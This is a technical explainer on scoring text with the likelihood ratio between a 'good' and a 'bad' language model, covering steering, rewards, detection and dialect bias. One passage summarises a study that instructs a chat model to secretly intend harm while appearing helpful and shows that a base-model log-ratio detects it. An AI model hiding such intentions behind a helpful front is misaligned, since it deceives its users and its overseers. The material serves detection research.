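# When the likelihood ratio between a good and a bad model tracks the property we want

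## Scoring text with two models

A likelihood-ratio score is the probability one language model gives a piece of text divided by the probability another model gives the same text. Most users take its logarithm. The good model mostly produces the kind of text somebody wants, and the bad model mostly produces the kind they want to avoid, so a text far more probable under the good model is presumably of the wanted kind. Papers also call the two models expert and anti-expert, expert and amateur, or strong and weak. The property is the quality a builder wants the score to track, such as harmlessness, truthfulness or helpfulness.

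Developers use such scores to steer what a model writes, rank or label responses, reward a model during training, and detect unwanted text or behaviour. The statistical theory of the ratio dates from 1933 and addresses a narrower problem than most of these uses.

### From tokens to a whole response

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. In an example from *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and computes new probabilities for the next position. After "all", the probability of "the" is 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

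The same multiplication runs to the end of a response. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ,

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. Ordinary training adjusts the model to raise this same quantity, the log-probability, for the text in its corpus (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The model's probabilities therefore reflect everything about that corpus, including dialect and formatting.

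The last factor is the probability of the end marker, a special token that closes the response and is easy to leave out. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, note that without it the probabilities of all sentences of any one length add up to one, so the model defines a separate distribution for each length instead of a single distribution over all sentences. Two models can also differ a good deal in when they end a response, and a score for whole responses has to include that difference.

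Products of probabilities shrink quickly. In Jurafsky and Martin's small restaurant corpus, "I want English food" has a probability of 0.000031. A 500-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.2 comes out near 10⁻³⁵⁰, which a computer's standard number format rounds to zero. Logarithms avoid this because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. The same response has a log-probability of about −805 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A difference of one nat is a factor of e (about 2.72) in probability, 0.69 nats is a factor of two, and 2.3 nats is a factor of ten.

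### The log-ratio and its average

One model's log-probability is a poor score for most purposes. Every extra token lowers it, so long responses score lower than short ones, and rare names lower it regardless of the claims in the text. Subtracting a second model's log-probability cancels the effects that are the same in both models. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) describes the result as a difference between data of interest and a reference. Adding this difference to the reference's log-probability recovers the log-probability of interest.

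Write G for the good model's probabilities and B for the bad model's. The log-ratio of a response is

s(y) = log G(y | x) − log B(y | x),

and since each term is a sum over tokens, the log-ratio is a sum of per-token log-ratios. Suppose the prompt asks whether a painkiller is safe with a glass of wine, and the response is "Ask a pharmacist", which makes three word tokens and an end marker. With made-up probabilities:

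| Token | Good model | Bad model | Ratio | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | +1.386 |
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| pharmacist | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | +1.099 |
| end marker | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| Whole response | 0.006 | 0.001 | 6 | +1.792 |

The response is six times as probable under the good model, a log-ratio of 1.792 nats. The word "a" adds nothing to it. The end marker lowers the log-ratio by 0.693 nats because this good model usually continues with an explanation, though brevity has no bearing on whether the advice is safe. Length is a nuisance here, meaning a feature other than the property we want on which the two models also differ. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a response a million times less probable under both models would also score 1.792.

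Averaging the log-ratio over the good model's own responses gives the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from the bad model to the good one:

D(G‖B) = Σ G(y) log [G(y) / B(y)], summing over all responses y.

The KL divergence D(G‖B) is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the models generally changes its value. Suppose half of the good model's responses recommend a pharmacist, compared with one in a hundred of the bad model's, and the models differ in nothing else. Then D(G‖B) is 1.61 nats, while D(B‖G), the average of the opposite log ratio over the bad model's responses, is 0.64. So responses from the good model score +1.61 on average and responses from the bad model −0.64. Text by a person or a third model could have any average score, positive or negative.

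### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose we have to decide which of two known sources an item came from. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) distinguished the two possible errors and compared them to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. Which error is worse depends on the consequences, and they left that judgment to the investigator. They set out to make one error as rare as possible while holding the rate of the other fixed.

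The answer is to threshold the ratio. Let G be the source to detect and B the alternative, and let a test φ(y) be the probability of flagging item y as coming from G. Its false-alarm rate is Σ B(y)φ(y) and its detection rate is Σ G(y)φ(y). In the modern form that Tabri (2026), in *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma*, gives, for any permitted false-alarm rate α between 0 and 1 there are a threshold t and a number η between 0 and 1 such that the test

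φ(y) = 1 if G(y) > t·B(y), η if G(y) = t·B(y), 0 if G(y) < t·B(y)

has a false-alarm rate of exactly α, and no test with a false-alarm rate of α or less detects more. Because the logarithm always increases with its argument, a threshold on the log-ratio does the same job.

Tabri gives an example with three possible items, a, b and c. Source B produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and source G with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the ratios of G to B are 0.4, 1 and 2.5. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 0.35, the best test always flags c, which contributes 0.2 to that rate, and flags b half the time, which contributes the other 0.15. It detects 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 of the items from G. A test that always flagged b, and flagged c a quarter of the time, would have the same false-alarm rate but detect only 0.425.

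Flagging an item y adds B(y) to the false-alarm rate and G(y) to the detection rate, so the ratio G(y)/B(y) is the detection gained per unit of false alarm. With a fixed limit on false alarms, the sensible plan is to flag the items with the highest ratios first and stop at the limit. Neyman and Pearson's proof follows much the same reasoning. It compares the threshold rule with any other rule that has the same false-alarm rate. Once the items that both rules flag are set aside, the remaining items on each side contribute equally to the false-alarm rate. The threshold rule's remaining items all have ratios at or above the threshold and the other rule's all have ratios at or below it, so the other rule cannot have a higher detection rate.

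Watermarking comes close to the lemma's setting because the developer knows both the marked and the unmarked process. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's output so that software can recognise it later. *TANGO* (2026) derives the log-ratio for one such scheme as a sum over tokens. Under three approximations, thresholding this sum is equivalent to thresholding the number of tokens that match the pattern, and by the lemma this test catches the largest share of watermarked texts for its false-alarm rate. The developer wants to know whether the text came from the watermarked model, so the property of interest is the text's source.

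The true distributions are usually unavailable, so the ratio has to be computed with a substitute. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tests both the exact ratio and a substitute. A small chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, answered everyday dilemmas (such as "The cashier gave me too much change, what should I do?") under a hidden instruction that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpful and honest. Amram filtered out any answer that looked harmful or odd. Scoring the remaining answers with the same model and the real instructions gives the exact ratio, apart from the effect of the filtering, and so sets a ceiling on how well the substitute can do. The substitute replaces the two models with a single base model, the network before chat training. Amram used it to compute each answer's log-probability after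 a description of a secretly harmful assistant and again after a neutral description.

The substitute's log-ratio, summed over 30 answers, separated the secretly harmful generator from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. (AUC is the chance that a random batch from one source scores higher than a random batch from the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when asked directly which assistant had written the answers, and the generating model scored 0.36. Much of the log-ratio's accuracy comes from adding up weak evidence. In a companion test on number sequences from a model told to love owls and a model told to love trains, the AUC was 0.62 with one sequence and 0.96 with thirty.

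The likelihood ratio is the best test for telling which of two sources produced a text, but the source may not be what we care about. The test uses every feature that separates the sources, including irrelevant ones. If the good model learned from British customer-service transcripts and the bad one from American forums, the spelling "colour" counts as evidence for the good model. Something similar happened when Amram replaced the specific description with a generic one of an assistant with a hidden intention. The score still picked out the secretly harmful answers (AUC 0.95), but it also picked out the owl-lover's answers perfectly, even though the owl-lover had no hidden intention. It was mostly detecting that the model had received some instruction.

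In a footnote, Neyman and Pearson considered samples that somebody will use if they pass the test and discard if they fail. They wrote that other ideas of value may then come in, and the problem is "no longer the simple one of discriminating between hypotheses". Choosing which responses to show to users, or to train on, is that kind of problem. Neyman and Pearson also noted that the best test against one alternative is generally not the best against another, so a ratio built around one bad model is not guaranteed to work for a different one.

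### Four uses, three questions

A system can steer generation by computing the ratio for each candidate next token and shifting probability towards the tokens with high ratios. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes two such methods, DExperts and GeDi. DExperts adds the contrast between an expert and an anti-expert to a base model's predictions. GeDi contrasts one auxiliary model's predictions under a desired and an undesired control code.

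To rank or label finished candidates without a human annotator, one scores each candidate and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses the difference between the log-probabilities of two open models, Llama and Gemma, as a reward model to rank individual tokens. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trains models on chosen and rejected responses, then ranks responses by the log-ratio between each trained model and its starting point, which is called the implicit reward.

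The ratio can also serve as the reward in training. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives to each token. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning where the reward is the log-ratio of the teacher to a reference model, with a KL penalty of equal weight for moving away from the reference. By default, the reference is the student before training.

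Detection is the use closest to the lemma. According to Amram, researchers use likelihood ratios to test whether a text contains a watermark or hidden instructions, whether a machine or a particular person wrote it, and whether it was in a model's training data.

Whether any of these methods works depends on three questions. The first is what the ratio would measure if both models matched their sources perfectly. For a watermark, it would measure the property itself, but for harmlessness it would also reflect any other differences between the two sources, which better models would not remove.

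The ratio between two fitted models can put texts in nearly the same order as the ideal ratio and still be the wrong size. Amram found that the base model's log-ratio overstated the evidence, so a score of 2.3 nats did not mean odds of ten to one. Correcting the score required samples from the audited model under each of the two hypotheses, which an auditor may be unable to get.

A detector scores text that already exists, whereas steering and training search for text that scores high, including kinds that were rare in both models' training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that when the reward is the log-ratio of a teacher to its reference and the KL penalty is too weak, the student can drift to text that is improbable under both the teacher and the reference. The ratio there is often large but no longer indicates improvement, so a reward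 that stays high can be a symptom of the drift.

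## Working out what the ratio measures

If both models match their sources exactly, Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) tells us what the log-ratio measures. Mix responses from the two sources, with a share p from the good source and 1 − p from the bad one, and pick a response y to a prompt x. The probability that it came from the good source is

P(good | x, y) = p·G(y | x) / [p·G(y | x) + (1 − p)·B(y | x)].

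The probability that it came from the bad source has the same denominator, so dividing the first by the second gives the odds:

P(good | x, y) / P(bad | x, y) = [p / (1 − p)] × [G(y | x) / B(y | x)].

Taking logarithms and rearranging,

log G(y | x) − log B(y | x) = log-odds that y came from the good source − log-odds before reading y.

So the log-ratio is how much reading a text should change our log-odds about where it came from. The earlier example, "Ask a pharmacist", had a ratio of 6. If half of the responses in the mixture come from the good source, the probability that this one did is 6/7, or 0.86. If one in a hundred does, the probability is 0.06. The log-ratio is 1.792 nats in both cases, and zero is the natural cutoff only when the two sources have equal shares.

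The share p can also depend on the prompt, for instance if the good source mostly answered medical questions and the bad one mostly legal questions. Conditioning both probabilities on the prompt keeps the question's topic out of the score. If the models score the prompt and response together as one text, the topic also counts as evidence.

*GeDi* (2020), short for generative discriminator, builds a steering method on this identity. Its class-conditional auxiliary model supplies G when the text follows a label for the wanted attribute, and B when it follows a label for the opposite. At each step, GeDi computes both probabilities for every possible next token and uses Bayes' rule to turn them into the probability that the text so far, extended by that token, belongs to the wanted class. This takes two passes through a small model, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to read every candidate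 continuation separately. GeDi then multiplies the large model's next-token probabilities by the class probability raised to the power λ, which sets the steering strength.

The prior log-odds enter GeDi's formula as a bias term. GeDi also divides the summed log-probabilities by the length of the text so far, because in a long text many small differences would otherwise push the class probability close to 0 or 1. For the four tokens of "Ask a pharmacist", the division reduces the log-likelihood ratio from 1.792 to 0.448, and the class probability at equal shares falls from 0.86 to 0.61, which is no longer the exact probability from Bayes' rule. The division doesn't change the order of candidates at one step, because they all have the same length, but it can change the order of finished responses of different lengths.

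The identity concerns only the source of a text, so a link to harmlessness or truthfulness needs a further condition.

### When the ratio depends only on the property

Let t(y) be the level of the property in response y, such as a harmlessness rating from 1 to 5. If the log-ratio is to track the property, any two responses with the same rating need the same log-ratio. This happens exactly when t is a sufficient statistic for the source: once we know the rating, the rest of the text carries no further information about which source it came from. By the Fisher–Neyman factorisation theorem, that is the same as being able to write

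G(y | x) = g_G(t(y)) × h(y) and B(y | x) = g_B(t(y)) × h(y)

for the prompt in question. The factor h covers everything else about the text, such as dialect, length and wording, and it has to be the same function for both sources. It then cancels, and the ratio is g_G(t)/g_B(t).

The converse also holds. If the ratio equals some function r(t(y)) of the rating alone, then G(y | x) = r(t(y)) × B(y | x), which is a factorisation with h = B, g_G = r and g_B = 1. So the ratio depends only on the property exactly when the property is sufficient for the source.

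Suppose we shuffled together all the responses rated 5 from both sources. If the rating is sufficient, nothing in the text would help a reader tell which source each response came from. Most pairs of real corpora would obviously fail this test, if only because of spelling, as with the British and American sources earlier.

When the condition holds, we can replace the whole text with its rating without changing the ratio. Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, proved a related theorem for fields such as particle physics, where simulators can generate data but cannot compute its probability. If a one-number summary of the data is monotonic with the likelihood ratio, the ratio computed from the summary equals the ratio for the full data. So if 60% of the good source's responses are rated 5, compared with 20% of the bad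 source's, every response with that rating has a ratio of exactly 3.

Sufficiency does not guarantee that the score rises with the property. Suppose the property is accuracy, the good source is a help desk with competent staff, and the bad source is a forum with many wrong answers and a few real experts. With made-up shares:

| Answer | Help desk (good) | Forum (bad) | Ratio | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
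| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | −1.79 |
| Mostly right | 0.85 | 0.30 | 2.83 | +1.04 |
| Expert | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

Even if the two sources differ only in accuracy, expert answers score below mostly right ones, so training on this score would push a model away from expert answers. The second requirement is therefore that g_G(t)/g_B(t) increases with t. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property, and *New Probabilistic Inequalities from Monotone Likelihood Ratio Property* (2010) uses it to derive bounds for hypothesis tests. A property with only two levels meets the requirement whenever the higher level is more common in the good source.

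The Bayes identity also suggests one way to get sufficiency, which is to have annotators sort a single pool of texts into good and bad. The log-ratio between the two piles is then the log-odds of the label, minus a constant. If the chance that an annotator approves a text depends only on its level of the property, so does the log-ratio. This condition can hold even if annotators make many mistakes, provided that they make them equally often on all texts with the same level. It can also hold if dialect is correlated with toxicity in the pool, but it fails if an annotator judges two equally harmless texts differently because of their dialect.

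### The property term and the nuisance term

When the condition fails, we can still separate what the property contributes from what everything else contributes. Let n stand for all the other features of the text. By the chain rule, and leaving the prompt out of the notation,

s(y) = log [G(t) / B(t)] + log [G(n | t) / B(n | t)].

The first part is the property term. The second part, the nuisance term, compares how common the text's other features are in the two sources among texts with the same level of the property. Sufficiency means the nuisance term is zero for every text.

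Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a similar split to recognise DNA from bacteria that a model had never seen. The log-probability from one model barely separated new bacteria from known ones (AUC 0.626). It depended heavily on the proportion of the bases guanine and cytosine, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. They therefore subtracted the log-probability given by a second model with the same architecture, trained on randomly mutated copies of the same sequences. The mutations destroy the patterns specific to the known bacteria while keeping the background statistics.

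Ren and colleagues' derivation has the background terms cancel, which happens only if the background and the specific patterns are independent and both models capture the background equally well. They had some reason to expect the terms to cancel because they made the second training set from the first. There is no such reason when the two corpora are collected separately, so the leftover background term could be any size.

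For example, suppose a text has only two features, independent within each source. It is free of insults with probability 0.99 under the good source and 0.40 under the bad one. It contains a dialect marker with probability 0.05 under the good source and 0.30 under the bad one. The absence of insults adds log(0.99/0.40) = +0.91 nats to the log-likelihood ratio, and the dialect marker adds log(0.05/0.30) = −1.79 nats.

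| Text | Property term | Nuisance term | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insult, no marker | +0.91 | +0.31 | +1.21 |
| No insult, marker | +0.91 | −1.79 | −0.89 |
| Insult, no marker | −4.09 | +0.31 | −3.79 |
| Insult, marker | −4.09 | −1.79 | −5.89 |

A harmless text in the dialect scores −0.89. This score correctly reflects the text's likely source, since only 29% of such texts in an even mixture come from the good source. It is wrong as a measure of harm, though, and a filter with its cutoff at zero would discard the text.

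The order of the four texts is still acceptable, since both harmless ones score above both insulting ones. With more markers, the order can be wrong. If a text could contain three independent markers, each with the same probabilities, a harmless text with all three would score −4.47, below an insulting text with none at −3.18. Markers in real text cluster, and a language model gives further markers a higher probability after the first, so later ones should lower the score less. But dialect can still affect the score at many points in a long text, while the text's harmlessness may depend on a single sentence.

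Averaging over the good source's own texts hides most of this. The average property term is 0.86 nats and the average nuisance term is 0.20, so dialect appears to account for about a fifth of the score. The nuisance average is small mainly because few of these texts contain the marker. In those that do, the nuisance term is twice the size of the property term and has the opposite sign.

### Dialect in a detoxification score

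Something very close to this example happened with GeDi. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used four methods to make GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model, less toxic: GeDi, further training on nontoxic text, a classifier that adjusts the model's internal state, and a filter that picks the least toxic of ten outputs. All four used training data from Civil Comments, a set of online comments that crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity. Xu and colleagues dropped comments where between 10% and 50% of the annotations were "toxic", which removed many of the disputed cases.

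They then measured the detoxified models' perplexity on pairs of nontoxic tweets, one in African-American English and the other an equivalent in White-Aligned English (the paper's term). Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives to each token, so it is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. The two tweets in a pair mean roughly the same thing, so if detoxification changes their perplexity by different amounts, the difference is mostly due to dialect.

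Without detoxification, perplexity was already about three times higher on the African-American English tweets. As Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's strength, the ratio climbed to almost 400. That increase is an extra penalty of about 4.9 nats per token. Their main comparison used a strength of only 0.3 because GeDi's default of 30 gave nearly infinite perplexities.

Crowdworkers saw a similar pattern when they compared text generated by plain GPT-2 and by a model detoxified with GeDi. They preferred the GeDi continuations for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African-American English as when it was in White-Aligned English. Some of the general loss of quality probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, but that would not easily explain why the gap between the dialects grew as the detoxification got stronger.

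The other methods, including ones that compute no ratio, had the same problem, so the labels are the most likely cause. Xu and colleagues describe two biases in the labels. One is that annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. This kind of error breaks sufficiency because it depends on dialect even when the level of harm is the same.

The other bias comes from the sample. Many toxic comments target minorities, so words such as "gay" or "Muslim" are more common in toxic text. If annotators judged every finished comment correctly, this correlation alone would add no nuisance term to the ratio for finished comments. But steering requires scoring unfinished comments too. Suppose 30% of comments that begin with "Muslims" turn out to be toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The exact log-ratio for that word is then log(0.70/0.30) − log(0.92/0.08),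 or −1.60 nats, although nothing toxic has appeared yet. This score is accurate, but steering with it would still make the model avoid the word.

With perfect training, it would make no difference whether we used the likelihood ratio or an ordinary classifier, since the Bayes identity converts one score into the other. In practice, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, found that class-conditional models rely less on accidental correlations. A classifier can stop learning once a few words separate most of the training examples, while a language model has to predict the whole text. On Civil Comments, their class-conditional model was right on 61.4% of the group of comments where it did worst, against 53.3% for a standard classifier. It was less accurate overall, at 79.8% against 90.6%. Its accuracy on the worst group was still 18 points below its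 overall accuracy, and no choice of architecture can correct biased labels.

### The log-ratio as a reward

A different derivation applies when the good model is a trained version of the bad one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to write responses that a reward r(x, y) rates highly, and charge it for moving away from the reference model it started as. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference. For one prompt, training tries to maximise

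J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β D(π‖π_ref),

where the sum runs over all responses and β sets the price of moving away. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) e^{r(x, y)/β})].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to one. Their sum is Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) e^{r(x, y)/β}, known as the partition function. Dividing by it produces a proper distribution,

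π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^{r(x, y)/β} / Z(x),

and the objective becomes J(π) = β log Z(x) − β D(π‖π*). Nothing we do to π changes Z(x), and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this formula around to get the reward from the two models:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

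*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that this requires both models to give nonzero probability to every response under consideration, and Z(x) to be finite.

In the painkiller example, suppose that β = 0.5, there are only three possible responses, and the reward model is biased toward long answers. It therefore gives a padded version of the pharmacist advice a higher reward than the short version.

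| Response | Reward | Reference | Trained | Log-ratio (nats) | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's fine" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.04 | −2.61 | −1.31 |
| "Ask a pharmacist" | 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.61 | −0.31 |
| Padded pharmacist advice | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +1.39 | +0.69 |

Here β log Z(x) is 1.31, and adding it to the last column recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. The short pharmacist advice has a negative log-ratio even though its reward is positive, because so much probability moved to the padded version. The Bayes reading still holds, so the same log-ratio is also how much reading the response changes our log-odds that the trained model, rather than the reference, wrote it.

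The formula recovers the reward that training used, including any reward for padding. If a reward adds a points for each unit of the property and b points for each unit of a nuisance, the log-ratio contains (a·t + b·n)/β, where t and n are the amounts of the property and the nuisance. Dialect is a realistic example of a nuisance. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested explicit reward models, which output a score through a separate layer, on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Accuracy in matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for the African American Language texts, and the reward models often scored them below the mainstream versions. If a model were trained to the optimum on such a reward, its log-ratio would include the same preference.

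Subtracting a fixed correction for dialect probably wouldn't solve this. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that reward models scored isolated words found only in African American English higher than those found only in Standard American English. But in full reasoning problems, the models penalised African American English by amounts that varied with the task and the model.

Recovering the reward also depends on training having reached the optimum. Every model is the optimum for its own implicit reward, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, so we can always compute a log-ratio and call it a reward. With β = 1, the good model in the first example is optimal for the reward s(y) with the bad model as its reference, though nobody trained one from the other. If a developer stops training early, or the model picks up a formatting habit during training, the log-ratio describes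 the resulting model and may differ from the reward used to train it.

Even at the optimum, the log-ratio and the trained model's own probabilities can rank two responses differently. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the trained model's log-odds between two responses as the reference's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. Suppose the reference gives a bad response 100 times the probability of a good one, so the log-odds of the good one are −4.61 nats. A reward difference of 1 in favour of the good response, with β = 0.5, adds 2 nats. The total is −2.61 nats, so the trained model still gives the bad response about 14 times the probability of the good one. Yang and colleagues treat this as a flaw in training methods that aim only for an advantage over the reference. For scoring, it favours the ratio, which ranks the two responses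 correctly here.

A large log-ratio also doesn't prove that the reference model needed improving. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a broad family of preference-training methods cannot improve a model on prompts it handles badly without also making it worse on prompts where it was already ideal.

The term β log Z(x) limits comparisons across prompts. It depends on the prompt, and computing it would require a sum over every possible response, so in practice people leave it out. It cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of human choice, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is 1/(1 + e^{−(r₁ − r₂)}), which depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues showed that adding any function of the prompt to a reward changes neither these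 preferences nor the optimal model, so neither preference data nor the trained model contains the missing term.

For example, suppose every response to one prompt earns a reward of 5 and every response to another earns 0. Training gives the model no incentive to change on either prompt, so the log-ratio is zero throughout, even though the first prompt's responses all earn a much higher reward. A developer who scores one response to each of a thousand prompts by log-ratio and keeps the top hundred would therefore tend to select prompts on which training changed the model a lot. Sampling several responses to each prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one avoids this problem.

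## Choosing the good and the bad model

The good and the bad model should differ only in the property, so that the nuisance term is zero. In the earlier example, a harmless text with a dialect marker scored −0.89 nats. If both sources had used the marker equally often, the text would have scored +0.91, the same as a harmless text without the marker.

The rule doesn't restrict the habits that the two models share. Two models that both write like irritable forum users can make a good pair for detecting insults, as long as only one of them insults people.

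The two models also have to differ enough in the property to outweigh their other differences, since no real pair matches perfectly on everything else. Suppose the property term favours the better of two responses by 2 nats, while everything else adds a normally distributed difference with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 nats. The score then picks the better response 84% of the time. If the models are so similar that the property term favours it by only 0.2 nats, the figure drops to 54%. If the property term stays at 2 nats but the standard deviation of the rest grows to 8 nats, the figure is 60%.

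The main trade-off in choosing a pair is that picking two very different models is the easiest way to get a large difference in the property, but such models usually differ in many other ways too.

### Two models from one set of comments

The steering method DExperts follows the rule fairly closely. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, wanted to stop GPT-2 Large from writing toxic text. For each candidate next token, they multiplied GPT-2's probability by a power of the ratio between a good and a bad model:

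P_steered(token) ∝ P(token) × [G(token) / B(token)]^λ.

With their setting of λ = 2, a token three times as probable under the good model as under the bad one has its probability multiplied by nine before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

Both models are versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the Civil Comments data. The good model was trained on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the bad model on 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic.

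Liu and colleagues trained the good model on internet comments so that it would cover the same domain as the bad one. Comments are short, informal and often argumentative, whereas GPT-2 was trained on web pages in general. If only the bad model had been trained on comments, the ratio would penalise anything that sounded like a comment, toxic or not. Liu and colleagues accept that no model of good behaviour is free of social biases.

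To see how much the good model mattered, Liu and colleagues also replaced it with plain GPT-2 Large. They generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 nontoxic prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. They measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model, and lower values mean more fluent text.

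| Setup | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no steering | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| Good model writing by itself | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| Steering with the bad model only | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| Steering with both models | 0.128 | 32.41 |

Adding the good model cut toxicity by a third and removed most of the damage to fluency. It also restored the variety of the text, which had fallen when only the bad model was used. Yet the good model's own output was nearly as toxic as GPT-2's, so its value came mostly from its contrast with the bad model.

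This test is imperfect because the good model also adds information about what nontoxic comments look like, which could explain part of the drop in toxicity. That information explains the gain in fluency less convincingly, because the good model's own text has a perplexity of 40.61, yet adding the model lowered the steered text's perplexity from 52 to 32. We would sooner expect that drop if the two models' shared comment style had cancelled out.

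An experiment on sentiment shows this cancelling. Liu and colleagues trained one model on positive film reviews and one on negative film reviews, with fewer than 5,000 reviews each. Used alone, the positive model tended to turn every text towards films. The negative model had the same tendency, so the ratio of the two mostly lacked it. On neutral prompts from the web, 80% of the positive model's continuations were positive, with a perplexity of 64. Steering GPT-2 Large with the ratio gave 94% positive continuations and a perplexity of 46. However, the positive model alone did better than the ratio on prompts that normally lead to negative text (44% positive, against 36%).

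The good and bad models need little training data. With about 650 comments for each model, or roughly three minutes of fine-tuning on one GPU, the method reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level on a sample of 1,000 prompts. More data reduced toxicity further. A small pair, with 124 million parameters per model, reached a toxicity probability of 0.118, slightly lower than the large pair's. The large pair also reduced the toxicity probability of a different model, GPT-3 Ada, from 0.515 to 0.111. The good and bad models therefore have to match each other much more closely than they have to match the model they steer.

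The good and bad models were not perfectly matched. Liu and colleagues trained each model for one pass over its data, and the nontoxic set had nine times as many tokens as the toxic set. The good model therefore got far more training in writing comments. Using equal-sized samples would have avoided this difference.

The choice of judge also matters, because toxicity classifiers often have the same biases against minorities as the training labels. A ratio with those biases would score better than it should. Liu and colleagues therefore asked people to compare continuations of 120 prompts. The raters judged the steered text less toxic than plain GPT-2's 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and found the two equally fluent. This difference is much smaller than the one in the table, partly because the raters compared single continuations, while the toxicity probability is based on the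 worst of 25.

### DExperts in later comparisons

Later results for DExperts vary a lot, partly because the test prompts differ. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, found that DExperts reduced toxic outputs on RealToxicityPrompts from 4.2% to 0.0%. It also reports that DExperts is slow for chatbots because it runs three models at every step. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) found a toxic rate of 56% for DExperts on 1,199 of the same benchmark's more challenging prompts. The two results are compatible, but the 0.0% rate clearly does not carry over to hard prompts.

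The worst result is in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025), where DExperts came last of nine systems on sentiment, with the intended sentiment in only 50.4% of its outputs. However, the appendix lists a strength of zero for DExperts. At λ = 0 the ratio drops out of the formula and the output is GPT-2 Large's, so the result is probably not evidence about the method. The 50.4% fits Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that plain GPT-2 continues neutral prompts positively 50.02% of the time.

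DExperts' defeat in an older multilingual study, *From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), is more informative. The study compared DExperts with a method called Goodtriever in six widely spoken languages. Both methods use the same formula and had the same data, with a few thousand toxic and nontoxic examples per language. Instead of using fine-tuned models, Goodtriever estimates the good and bad probabilities by looking up similar passages in a store of nontoxic text and a store of toxic text. It cut the average worst-case toxicity by 38%, compared with 28% for DExperts. So the ratio can be a sensible choice even when two fine-tuned models are not the best way to estimate it.

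### Making the bad data from the good data

Collecting two matching data sets is difficult, so Ren and colleagues trained their bad model on mutated copies of the DNA sequences they had used to train the good model. Those sequences came from ten classes of bacteria, and the test used 60 classes discovered later.

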